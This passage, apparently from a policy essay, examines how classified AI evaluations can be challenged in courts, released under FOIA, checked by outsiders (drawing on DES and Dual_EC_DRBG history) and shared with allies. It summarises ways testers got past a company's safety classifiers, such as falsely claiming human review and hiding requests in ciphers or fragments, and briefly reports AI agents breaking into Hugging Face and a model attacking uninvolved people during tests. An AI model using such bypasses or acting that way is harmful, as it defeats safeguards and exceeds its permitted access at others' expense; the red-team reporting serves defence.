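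Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since the directive cut off a product it was already selling. If the Amazon report was unclassified, Anthropic might have won access to it and the chance to answer it before the order took effect. A customer such as Legion would have a weaker claim, because the government had taken nothing from it directly. Ralls gives nobody a right to see classified evidence, so its value depends on how much of a finding an agency has left unclassified.

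The government can sometimes win in court without relying on classified evidence. Congress passed a law in 2024, after members received classified briefings, that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers couldn't see. In TikTok v. Garland (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public record, which included evidence about how much data the app collected and what powers China had over the owner. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not considered the classified evidence and wrote that such evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

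The TikTok case gives the government a practical reason to let its civilian testers publish. Officials could use a detailed public report on an American model, like the center's reports on Chinese ones, as evidence against its developer in court. An unpublished evaluation is less useful, because the judge may not want to rely on it and the developer will complain that it can't respond to it.

### Special advocates in Britain

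British courts have a more developed way of testing secret evidence. In a closed hearing, the judge considers the evidence without the affected person or their lawyers present. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, represents that person's interests and can challenge the evidence, argue that some of it should be public, and cross-examine government witnesses. Parliament created the role for immigration appeals in 1997 and extended closed hearings to civil cases generally in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

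The main weakness is that special advocates can't normally discuss the case with the person they represent once they have seen the secret material. Suppose a British minister had banned Fable 5 because of a classified test. A special advocate could read the whole test and ask why the government hadn't tried the same tasks on weaker models. But the advocate couldn't ask Anthropic's engineers whether a result looked odd, and would struggle to find an independent expert with the right clearance.

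In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled on control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that suspects had to be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the government wanted to keep that information secret. British courts don't require the same amount of disclosure in every kind of case, and a company fighting a commercial restriction might be told less than a person confined to their home.

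The case closest to Anthropic's is probably that of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. In 2009 the British Treasury banned UK financial firms from dealing with it because of concerns about Iran's nuclear program. The lower courts used closed hearings and special advocates. In 2013 the Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, at the government's request, and several justices said afterwards that it had been pointless. The Court struck down the ban, partly because the Treasury hadn't justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk, and partly because it hadn't given the bank a chance to respond first. The judges reached these conclusions on the open evidence, so the closed hearing added delay and expense without affecting the result. Anthropic's supporters made both complaints about the June directive.

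Closed hearings also disadvantage people outside the case. The judge may write a secret judgment alongside the public one, so later litigants may not know how the court reasoned. If a British court ruled in secret on how much help with hacking makes a model too dangerous to sell, other developers would have trouble complying with the standard. American courts have nothing as general as the British system, although US judges can sometimes let cleared lawyers see secret evidence.

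### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

People who have no dispute with the government can still ask for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if it refuses, the requester can sue. The agency then usually has to produce a Vaughn index, which lists the records it withheld and its reasons for withholding them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors threats to democratic institutions, used the act to request records on the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House had finished but not published. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7, it asked for the framework's text, the companies taking part, and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse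 that works with companies to find and fix software flaws. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS.

The group didn't ask for the secret benchmarks or thresholds. Officials had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but one added, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners.

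After three weeks, no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up the request. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director) and asked the court to make the agencies release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that each new model would be subject to rules that outsiders could not examine, and that a ruling months later would come too late. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE.

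The two sides then reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. But on October 30 the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

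The index covers 30 records with a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

| Records withheld | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

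Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government used Exemption 5 to claim several privileges, including those for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

The claim that the framework is classified is the most surprising, given what officials said in August. They may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document afterwards. The White House's classification order lets an agency classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision and the agency hasn't already released the record to the public. The office told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That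 phrase doesn't match any of the order's three classification levels, though it is closest to Top Secret. If the framework is that sensitive, a judge may want to know which company staff have read it and whether they all have clearances.

The other grounds for withholding the whole framework also look weak. The 2015 act protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government, but the government wrote this framework itself. The privilege for internal deliberations mainly covers advice that officials give before a decision, but the framework appears to be the final version. The broader privilege for presidential communications might cover it. The agencies must also release any part that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but they say they can release nothing from its 60 pages. Seven pages on matters like confidentiality and intellectual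 property probably contain at least one paragraph that could be released.

The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help a foreign spy find the one with the weakest security. But the government could perhaps release the selection criteria without the names. Officials were already telling labs in June which partners they had cleared, about five weeks before the date on the framework.

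The draft executive order is the only record that the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. According to the index, it includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Courts often protect such legal advice from disclosure. If the judge did so here, the public would have no official explanation of which law allows the program, even if the judge ordered the government to release the framework itself. The index lists no record of the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

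Bot Mutiny reports finding no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6. If the case continues, the judge will decide each claim afresh, though judges usually give a lot of weight to what officials say about national security. The act also lets the judge read the records in private, which would be quick because they total only 60 pages.

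## Public debate over advice that cannot be checked: the record from encryption

When the evidence behind official advice on AI is classified, people outside government have to decide how far to trust the advice without seeing that evidence. They have had the same problem with encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also advises on the codes Americans use, so it has reasons to recommend both strong encryption and encryption that only it can break. Outsiders suspected it of sabotaging two civilian standards. They were mostly wrong about the Data Encryption Standard of 1977 and almost certainly right about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006.

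### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, invited proposals for a single encryption method that banks, companies and civilian agencies could all use. IBM submitted a design the next year, and the bureau, which had little expertise in codes, asked the NSA to assess it. The bureau published the design in 1975 and adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977.

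DES scrambles data in blocks of 64 bits, with 16 rounds for each block. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the secret key, then replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed tables, called S-boxes. The cipher's security depends heavily on these tables, because an attacker could undo the other steps with fairly simple algebra. The bureau published the tables but not the reasons for the numbers in them.

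Critics worried that the numbers hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key. They also thought the 56-bit key was too short. It had about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1977 the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with access to secret material and published a short unclassified summary in 1978. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, but had not tampered with the design. As far as anyone knows today, this was roughly correct. But the committee gave no technical reasons that a cryptographer could test, and official summaries can be wrong, as the 2002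 US estimate of Iraq's weapons was. Many cryptographers stayed suspicious for another decade.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way to attack ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that turn up more often than they would by chance reveal bits of the key. The method broke several other ciphers, but even an improved version from 1992 needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break full DES, so it wasn't practical. When Biham and Shamir made small changes to the S-boxes, however, DES became much easier to break. Somebody had evidently chosen the original tables to resist this kind of attack before it was published.

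Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed this in 1994. The team knew about the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, they kept quiet because explaining the S-boxes would have taught other countries how to use the attack.

The critics were right about the key, though. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits and had compromised on 56. Its secret advice was therefore good on the tables but self-interested on the key. Diffie and Hellman could show the problem with the key almost immediately, using arithmetic, but the trapdoor question took 15 years to settle because outsiders first had to invent mathematics that the NSA already had.

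### Dual_EC_DRBG

An attacker who can predict the random numbers a computer uses to make its encryption keys can read its messages without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted and which was far slower than the others.

It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The important property of these curves is a kind of multiplication that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knew, practically impossible to undo. Anyone can multiply Q by a number, but someone who sees only the result can't work out what the number was. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

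1. It outputs most of the digits of s × Q.
2. It replaces s with a new secret number, which it takes from s × P.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = e × Q. They see one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover s × Q. Then they multiply it by e:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

This gives them the generator's next secret number, and with it everything the generator will output from then on.

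Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door, and they couldn't have proved that it had. A suitable e exists for any two points, so the question was whether anybody knew it. The standard's developers had not shown how they chose P and Q.

NIST kept the generator for six more years. In September 2013 The New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had written the standard and that the agency's memos appeared to confirm the weakness was deliberate. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST withdrew the generator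 in 2014.

The NSA also couldn't keep such a trapdoor to itself. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside researchers found that one of the changes replaced Q with a different point, which probably let the intruders decrypt private traffic.

The affair also cast doubt on standards that were probably sound. In 2000, NIST had published elliptic curves using starting values from the NSA, and cryptographers wondered whether the curves hid a back door too. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, credits researchers at Anthropic with clearing them in October 2026.

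### Can outsiders check AI findings the same way?

The people who checked DES and Dual_EC_DRBG had the complete published designs, needed little equipment, and were free to publish their findings. Anyone who doubted them could repeat the work. Even so, they could show only that a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was possible, and the evidence that the NSA had probably built one came from a leak.

Findings on hacking come closest to meeting these conditions. If an agency announces that a model can break into a certain type of software, an outside researcher with a similar model can try it on a test computer, and a working attack would confirm the claim. The main obstacle is that the researcher may only have access to a public version that refuses to help.

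In biology the work is much slower. To test whether a model helps novices grow a virus, researchers need volunteers, a laboratory, a comparison group and probably months. They would have to use a harmless organism, so a skeptic could object that the result might not apply to a dangerous one. If the model did help, they couldn't responsibly publish all the details.

Nuclear findings are the hardest to check, because outsiders can't grade the answers and the born-secret rule might stop them from publishing a proof. Outsiders could check only the method, such as whether the testers had a fair comparison group, and only if the government described it.

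In all these fields, a reassuring verdict is harder to check than an alarming one. For example, a researcher who fails to get dangerous help from an AI model may not have tried hard enough. Advice about AI also has to be checked much sooner. An answer about a model would be mostly of historical interest after two years, whereas an answer about DES still had some value after 15 because people used DES for more than two decades.

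### The December 2026 dispute

AI companies have recently started finding weaknesses in encryption itself, and they published the first ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a newer method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders could easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and even with a machine-checked proof, experts would have to make sure that the proof established the right statement.

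The companies took their next discoveries to the government. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. It said in a press release that the discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies backed the advice. According to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto 2026), the NSA didn't specify which systems were affected.

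Outsiders started guessing what the problem was. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, posted that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods for securing web traffic. He then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, calls "not very clear".

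Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used encryption library, made a more careful inference in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. Valsorda concluded from which algorithms the agency had flagged that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. This may well be right, but the absence of P-256 from the new advice is weak evidence for it, because the NSA had already dropped the curve from its approved list for those government networks in 2015, without much explanation. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h asks how badly P-256 is damaged and answers "No idea".

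In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) blames this confusion on official silence. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one short statement that named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for it. The NSA has been the most useful source of technical information so far, but after Dual_EC_DRBG many cryptographers won't take its word. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. That is a reasonable question given the history of DES, but nobody without a clearance can answer it.

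### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the request came weeks before the public warning. Two anonymous sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, said that Google had also paused. They said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and that it might seek a "first look" at any significant findings.

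VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, and that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause. The agency could believe that it isn't slowing AI in general and still have asked for a halt to one type of research.

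In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", which suggests that nobody planted them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

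The statement gave outsiders nothing to test. If the attack is practical against shorter keys, the companies could prove it without revealing how it works by solving one of the challenge problems that cryptographers publish for this purpose, since anyone can check a solution in moments. If the attack is only a theoretical speed-up, as some outsiders think, the companies may have no similar way to prove it.

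Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, accepts the need for careful disclosure. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, because defenders may need time to respond to a discovery. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. Modern encryption is strong largely because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and she doesn't think anyone can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but Soghoian makes much the same point about borders.

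History partly supports them. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years after IBM found it. But when British government mathematicians secretly invented the main methods of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, American academics rediscovered them within about four years. AI probably shortens these delays. One of the sources in Geo News said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. That is far too little time to replace the world's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expect to need until the first half of 2027 just to convert their own systems.

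The argument for a pause is stronger if the main worry is theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. No one can steal an attack that a company never developed, and careful disclosure works only if the company can keep its finding safe in the meantime. A short pause while companies improve their security therefore seems easier to defend than a permanent limit on who may do the research.

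The idea of a "first look" also predates AI. In 1981, after the NSA's director had warned that open research could harm national security, a mostly academic study group proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did, and the field still flourished. But they could ignore the NSA's objections. A clearance requirement might prevent some cryptographers from doing the work at all, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to see their own results. Reuters couldn't establish how the NSA would impose such a rule. The White House classification order would not normally cover mathematics that a company discovers by itself.

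### What the public can use instead

The most detailed public information on American models now usually comes from the companies that make them. They publish system cards, which are long reports on how they tested a new model and what they found. A system card can correct a vague official warning, but the company chooses the tests and wants to sell the model. The company may also have nothing to report on the most secret subjects. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it did not publish the results of the NNSA's tests of the model for nuclear risks, and that the agency gave even Anthropic only general measures and guidance.

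Independent evaluators have less commercial interest in a good result. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were then assigned to evaluate what had gone wrong. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls such groups the greatest concentration of expertise outside the AI developers. He worries that once officials classify important findings, intelligence agencies will argue that only they have the knowledge to make AI policy. He thinks evaluators could undercut this argument by becoming better at testing than the NSA.

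That seems achievable for questions about how AI agents behave, where the evaluators already have a lot of experience. It is much less likely for code-breaking or nuclear weapons. Evaluators also generally need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company can limit what they see or publish.

Government institutes can sometimes do better because they have both access and official standing. With the American center publishing less, Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best remaining official source on named American models. But it depends on companies' cooperation, and British officials also limit what they disclose. Tsai quotes a report that, in the December dispute, British cybersecurity officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and that there was "no immediate threat". This told the public little more than the Americans had.

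Researchers can also wait for a comparable model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 came out about four months after Opus 4.6 and roughly matched it at hacking, so outside teams could run their own tests at that level without any company's permission and with the safeguards removed. That wait is much shorter than the 15 years that the S-boxes took, but it still doesn't help anyone decide whether to release today's most capable model. Attackers can also download the comparable model as soon as researchers can.

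## Passing findings to allied governments and institutes

Allied governments can receive American secrets that the public can't, because they have promised to protect them. But most sharing arrangements cover intelligence agencies and armed forces, while the allied officials who test AI models often work for civilian bodies. An ally's intelligence agency could therefore know about a dangerous result without its AI institute knowing.

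### Release markings

When an American spy agency classifies a report, it also has to decide which foreigners may see it. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, sets out four markings:

- NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars every foreign government unless the agency that produced the information consents.
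- REL TO lists the countries that may have a copy. A Defense Security Service training pamphlet gives the example of a Secret passage marked "REL TO USA, JPN", which Japan may receive.
- DISPLAY ONLY lets officials from the listed countries look at the information but not keep it. Engineers trying to repeat an AI test would find this awkward, because they would need to keep checking the settings.
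- RELIDO leaves the decision to a senior disclosure official, who needn't go back to the agency that wrote the report.

A document with several parts takes the most protective marking among them, so one NOFORN paragraph could keep the whole report from the British. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the directive behind the markings, tells agencies to separate such passages from the rest when feasible, for example with a tear line that lets staff detach the shareable part. *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2015) reported that the directive, dated March 2013, did not become public until October 2015.

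Under the directive, the Commerce Department's testing center could ask the NSA to release a finding to its British counterpart. The NSA should normally answer within seven working days, give written reasons if it refuses, and consider alternative wording. That is much faster than the appeals process for declassification.

Agencies must expect the release to benefit the United States, and they normally need confidence that the recipient will protect the information and won't pass it on or use it for another purpose without approval. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* also generally bars agencies from releasing intelligence about the recipient country unless the Director of National Intelligence approves. This could matter a lot for hacking tests. If the NSA found that a model could break into the German tax system, Germany would have the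 most urgent need for the finding, but the NSA might need the Director's approval to share it.

Even an unclassified finding can't always be shared with allies. According to DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, defense staff can also put the NOFORN marking on some controlled unclassified information, including certain nuclear information. Green card holders can't read information with this marking either, which could exclude some of the foreign-born researchers who work on AI in the United States.

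### Security agreements and the Five Eyes

A release marking allows an agency to share a secret with another government, and a bilateral security agreement sets out how the recipient must protect it. The United States has such agreements with Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union, among others. They don't oblige either side to share anything, but they typically require the recipient to protect the information about as well as the United States does and to show it only to cleared people who need it.

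The recipient also needs people who can get security clearance. Japan did not extend its clearance system to economic secrets, such as weaknesses in critical infrastructure, until 2025. Before that, a Japanese civilian working on AI might have had no way to qualify to read an American report on hacking power stations.

The Five Eyes partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of code-breaking in the Second World War, is much closer. According to an old NSA staff newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, signals intelligence without a NOFORN or REL TO marking is automatically releasable to "Second Party" partners, meaning the other four. It is unclear whether this default would apply to AI test results, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, because signals intelligence mostly consists of intercepted communications.

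In all these arrangements, a recipient needs the originator's consent to pass the material to anyone outside the agreed group. If the NSA released a finding only to GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, GCHQ would need the NSA's consent before telling Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute would need the NSA's consent again before telling the EU.

British courts tested this rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantanamo Bay. Mohamed wanted the courts to publish seven paragraphs summarizing what American officials had told British intelligence about his earlier treatment. The foreign secretary objected that publication would break the rule and might lead Washington to share less. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American judge had already accepted Mohamed's account in a public ruling. In 2013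 Parliament barred courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence in such cases. An American official deciding whether to send an AI finding to an allied regulator would have reason to worry that courts in the regulator's country could order its disclosure, even if the regulator kept its promises.

### Why nuclear findings need a separate agreement

ODNI's rules don't apply to Restricted Data, the nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created. The government may share this information with other countries only under an agreement for cooperation that meets the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act.

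Section 144 of the act limits what such agreements can cover. One part lets the Defense Department share information that an ally needs for defense planning, for training people to use or defend against nuclear weapons, or for judging an enemy's nuclear capabilities. A stricter part allows the exchange of weapon design information only if it is necessary to improve the other country's weapons and that country has already made "substantial progress" in developing them.

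Congress added the stricter part in 1958 with Britain in mind. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but the 1946 act cut their country off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain then developed its own weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, the day after the change became law, and made it permanent in 2024.

An AI test fits these purposes badly. A finding that a chatbot helped an amateur correct a bomb design wouldn't improve British warheads, though officials might be able to treat it as information about a potential enemy's capabilities. Even then, the finding would go to the defense ministry and its weapons laboratory. The AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and its staff would need American permission to see the data.

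Britain could ask its own weapons scientists to test the model, since they know enough to grade its answers. But they have exchanged secrets with the United States for more than 60 years, so they may need American consent before explaining their grades to anyone else.

Germany has a narrower form of military access. Under a 1964 agreement among NATO members, its armed forces can receive some American nuclear information for planning and training, because German aircraft would carry American bombs in a war. The agreement does not entitle civilian German agencies to information on weapon design. Japan has no known agreement of this kind.

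### What could reach each ally

Suppose American testers have three things to share about one model. NNSA scientists have found that it can correct an error in a warhead design. The NSA has found that it can break into a common type of power-station controller. The Commerce center has written down how it runs its hacking tests, including the computing budget, number of attempts and grading rules.

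Germany isn't a separate member of the international network of AI institutes, so the most likely German recipient is the Federal Office for Information Security, a civilian agency. The table shows the most likely routes under the public rules, but governments may have secret arrangements that allow more.

| Recipient | Nuclear finding (Restricted Data) | Cyber finding (Secret) | Test method (unclassified) |
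|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 1958 agreement, but probably only as far as defense staff. Remove the design and any verdict on it. | REL TO marking, directly or through GCHQ. Remove NSA techniques. | Direct. Remove the live test questions. |
| German Federal Office for Information Security | No route for design information. Remove the design and any verdict on it. | Security agreement and a release decision. Remove NSA techniques and intelligence about German systems. | Direct or through the EU. Remove the live test questions. |
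| Japan AI Safety Institute | No known route. Remove the design and any verdict on it. | Security agreement, a release decision and cleared staff. Remove NSA techniques and intelligence about Japanese systems. | International network. Remove the live test questions. |
| EU AI Office | No known route. Remove the design and any verdict on it. | Security agreement and a release decision. Remove NSA techniques, and get consent before using the finding against a company. | International network. Remove the live test questions. |

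A biology finding would follow the cyber column, because no special statute makes it secret. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, recommends generally publishing high-level findings, except those that confirm a specific new biological threat or reveal an exploitable weakness in a model. These exceptions could well include the findings that an ally most needs.

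The EU AI Office has an extra problem because developers can challenge its fines under the EU's AI Act in court. In 2013 the EU's highest court upheld the cancellation of sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because EU authorities had no evidence to back up allegations they had received from a UN committee. A one-line American warning about a model would probably not be enough to uphold a fine either. But the office could use the warning to decide what to test, since the AI Act lets it demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself.

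The US and the EU may eventually agree on a more regular arrangement. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that a planned technology dialogue would probably cover frontier models, although the EU insisted that its laws were "not up for negotiation".

### Joint testing

An ally that tests a model itself needs American secrets much less. American release rules don't normally apply to results that the ally's own scientists produce.

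The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff, according to UK AISI. Their joint report that November, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered the model's biology skills and safeguards, among other things. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) argued that the report revealed significant shortcomings in both the skills and the safeguards.

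Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a more detailed account of later work. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's safety classifiers. Anthropic gave them models with full protection, models with none, and versions in between. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew whether a change to an attack was helping.

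The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers entirely. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into pieces that looked harmless. One attack worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only fixing that flaw. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak attack into one that worked on almost any request.

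Little of this required the two governments to share secrets. Each institute had its own agreement with Anthropic, which owned the models and could show them to both. The findings were also about safeguards, which a company can fix without learning how a weapon works. But Anthropic described the attacks only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were or whether the fixes worked.

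### The international network

The wider group of AI institutes, formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported.

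Members have run at least three joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. UK AISI's list of participants in the third test includes every member except the United States, which is also missing from the Australian list for the language test.

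The Americans have been more active on methods. Their center hosted a network meeting on automated testing in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST wrote two months later that the center would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the group. In July 2026 the network published shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose. The document is marked "Official", which Britain uses for routine government business.

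Shared software also helps. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing tool. If two institutes run the same test in Inspect and get different scores, they can rule out some differences in setup as the cause. The network would be a poor channel for secret results, because its members have very different security ties with Washington. Kenya and Singapore, for example, are outside both NATO and the Five Eyes.

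### Does the American framework limit sharing?

All this depends on developers being free to share their models with allies, which became unclear in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released the model without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the testers there. The reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

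A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic's earlier submissions to the British appear to conflict with that claim. The policy may have been new, or officials may have applied it inconsistently.

There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first. A model that is very good at hacking could find flaws in government networks, and each additional organization with access gives thieves another target. The British institute also had an accident in July, when Mythos 5 tried during a test to attack real people who were not involved. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month during an American company's test, so this isn't much of a reason to trust American testers more. Delay is also risky, because attackers may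 already be using any flaw that the British find after release.

The White House then allowed developers to give the institute early access again, according to a Reuters story citing The Telegraph, which The Straits Times published on October 12 as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the interruption as 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic it was probably at least a month, since Jones had reported the missing model by September 9.

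The reversal left the legal position unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on October 13, still listed as unknown whether the unpublished framework for testing frontier models prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The June executive order doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether a foreign institute could receive a model at the same time as the US government, or afterward as one of the "trusted partners".

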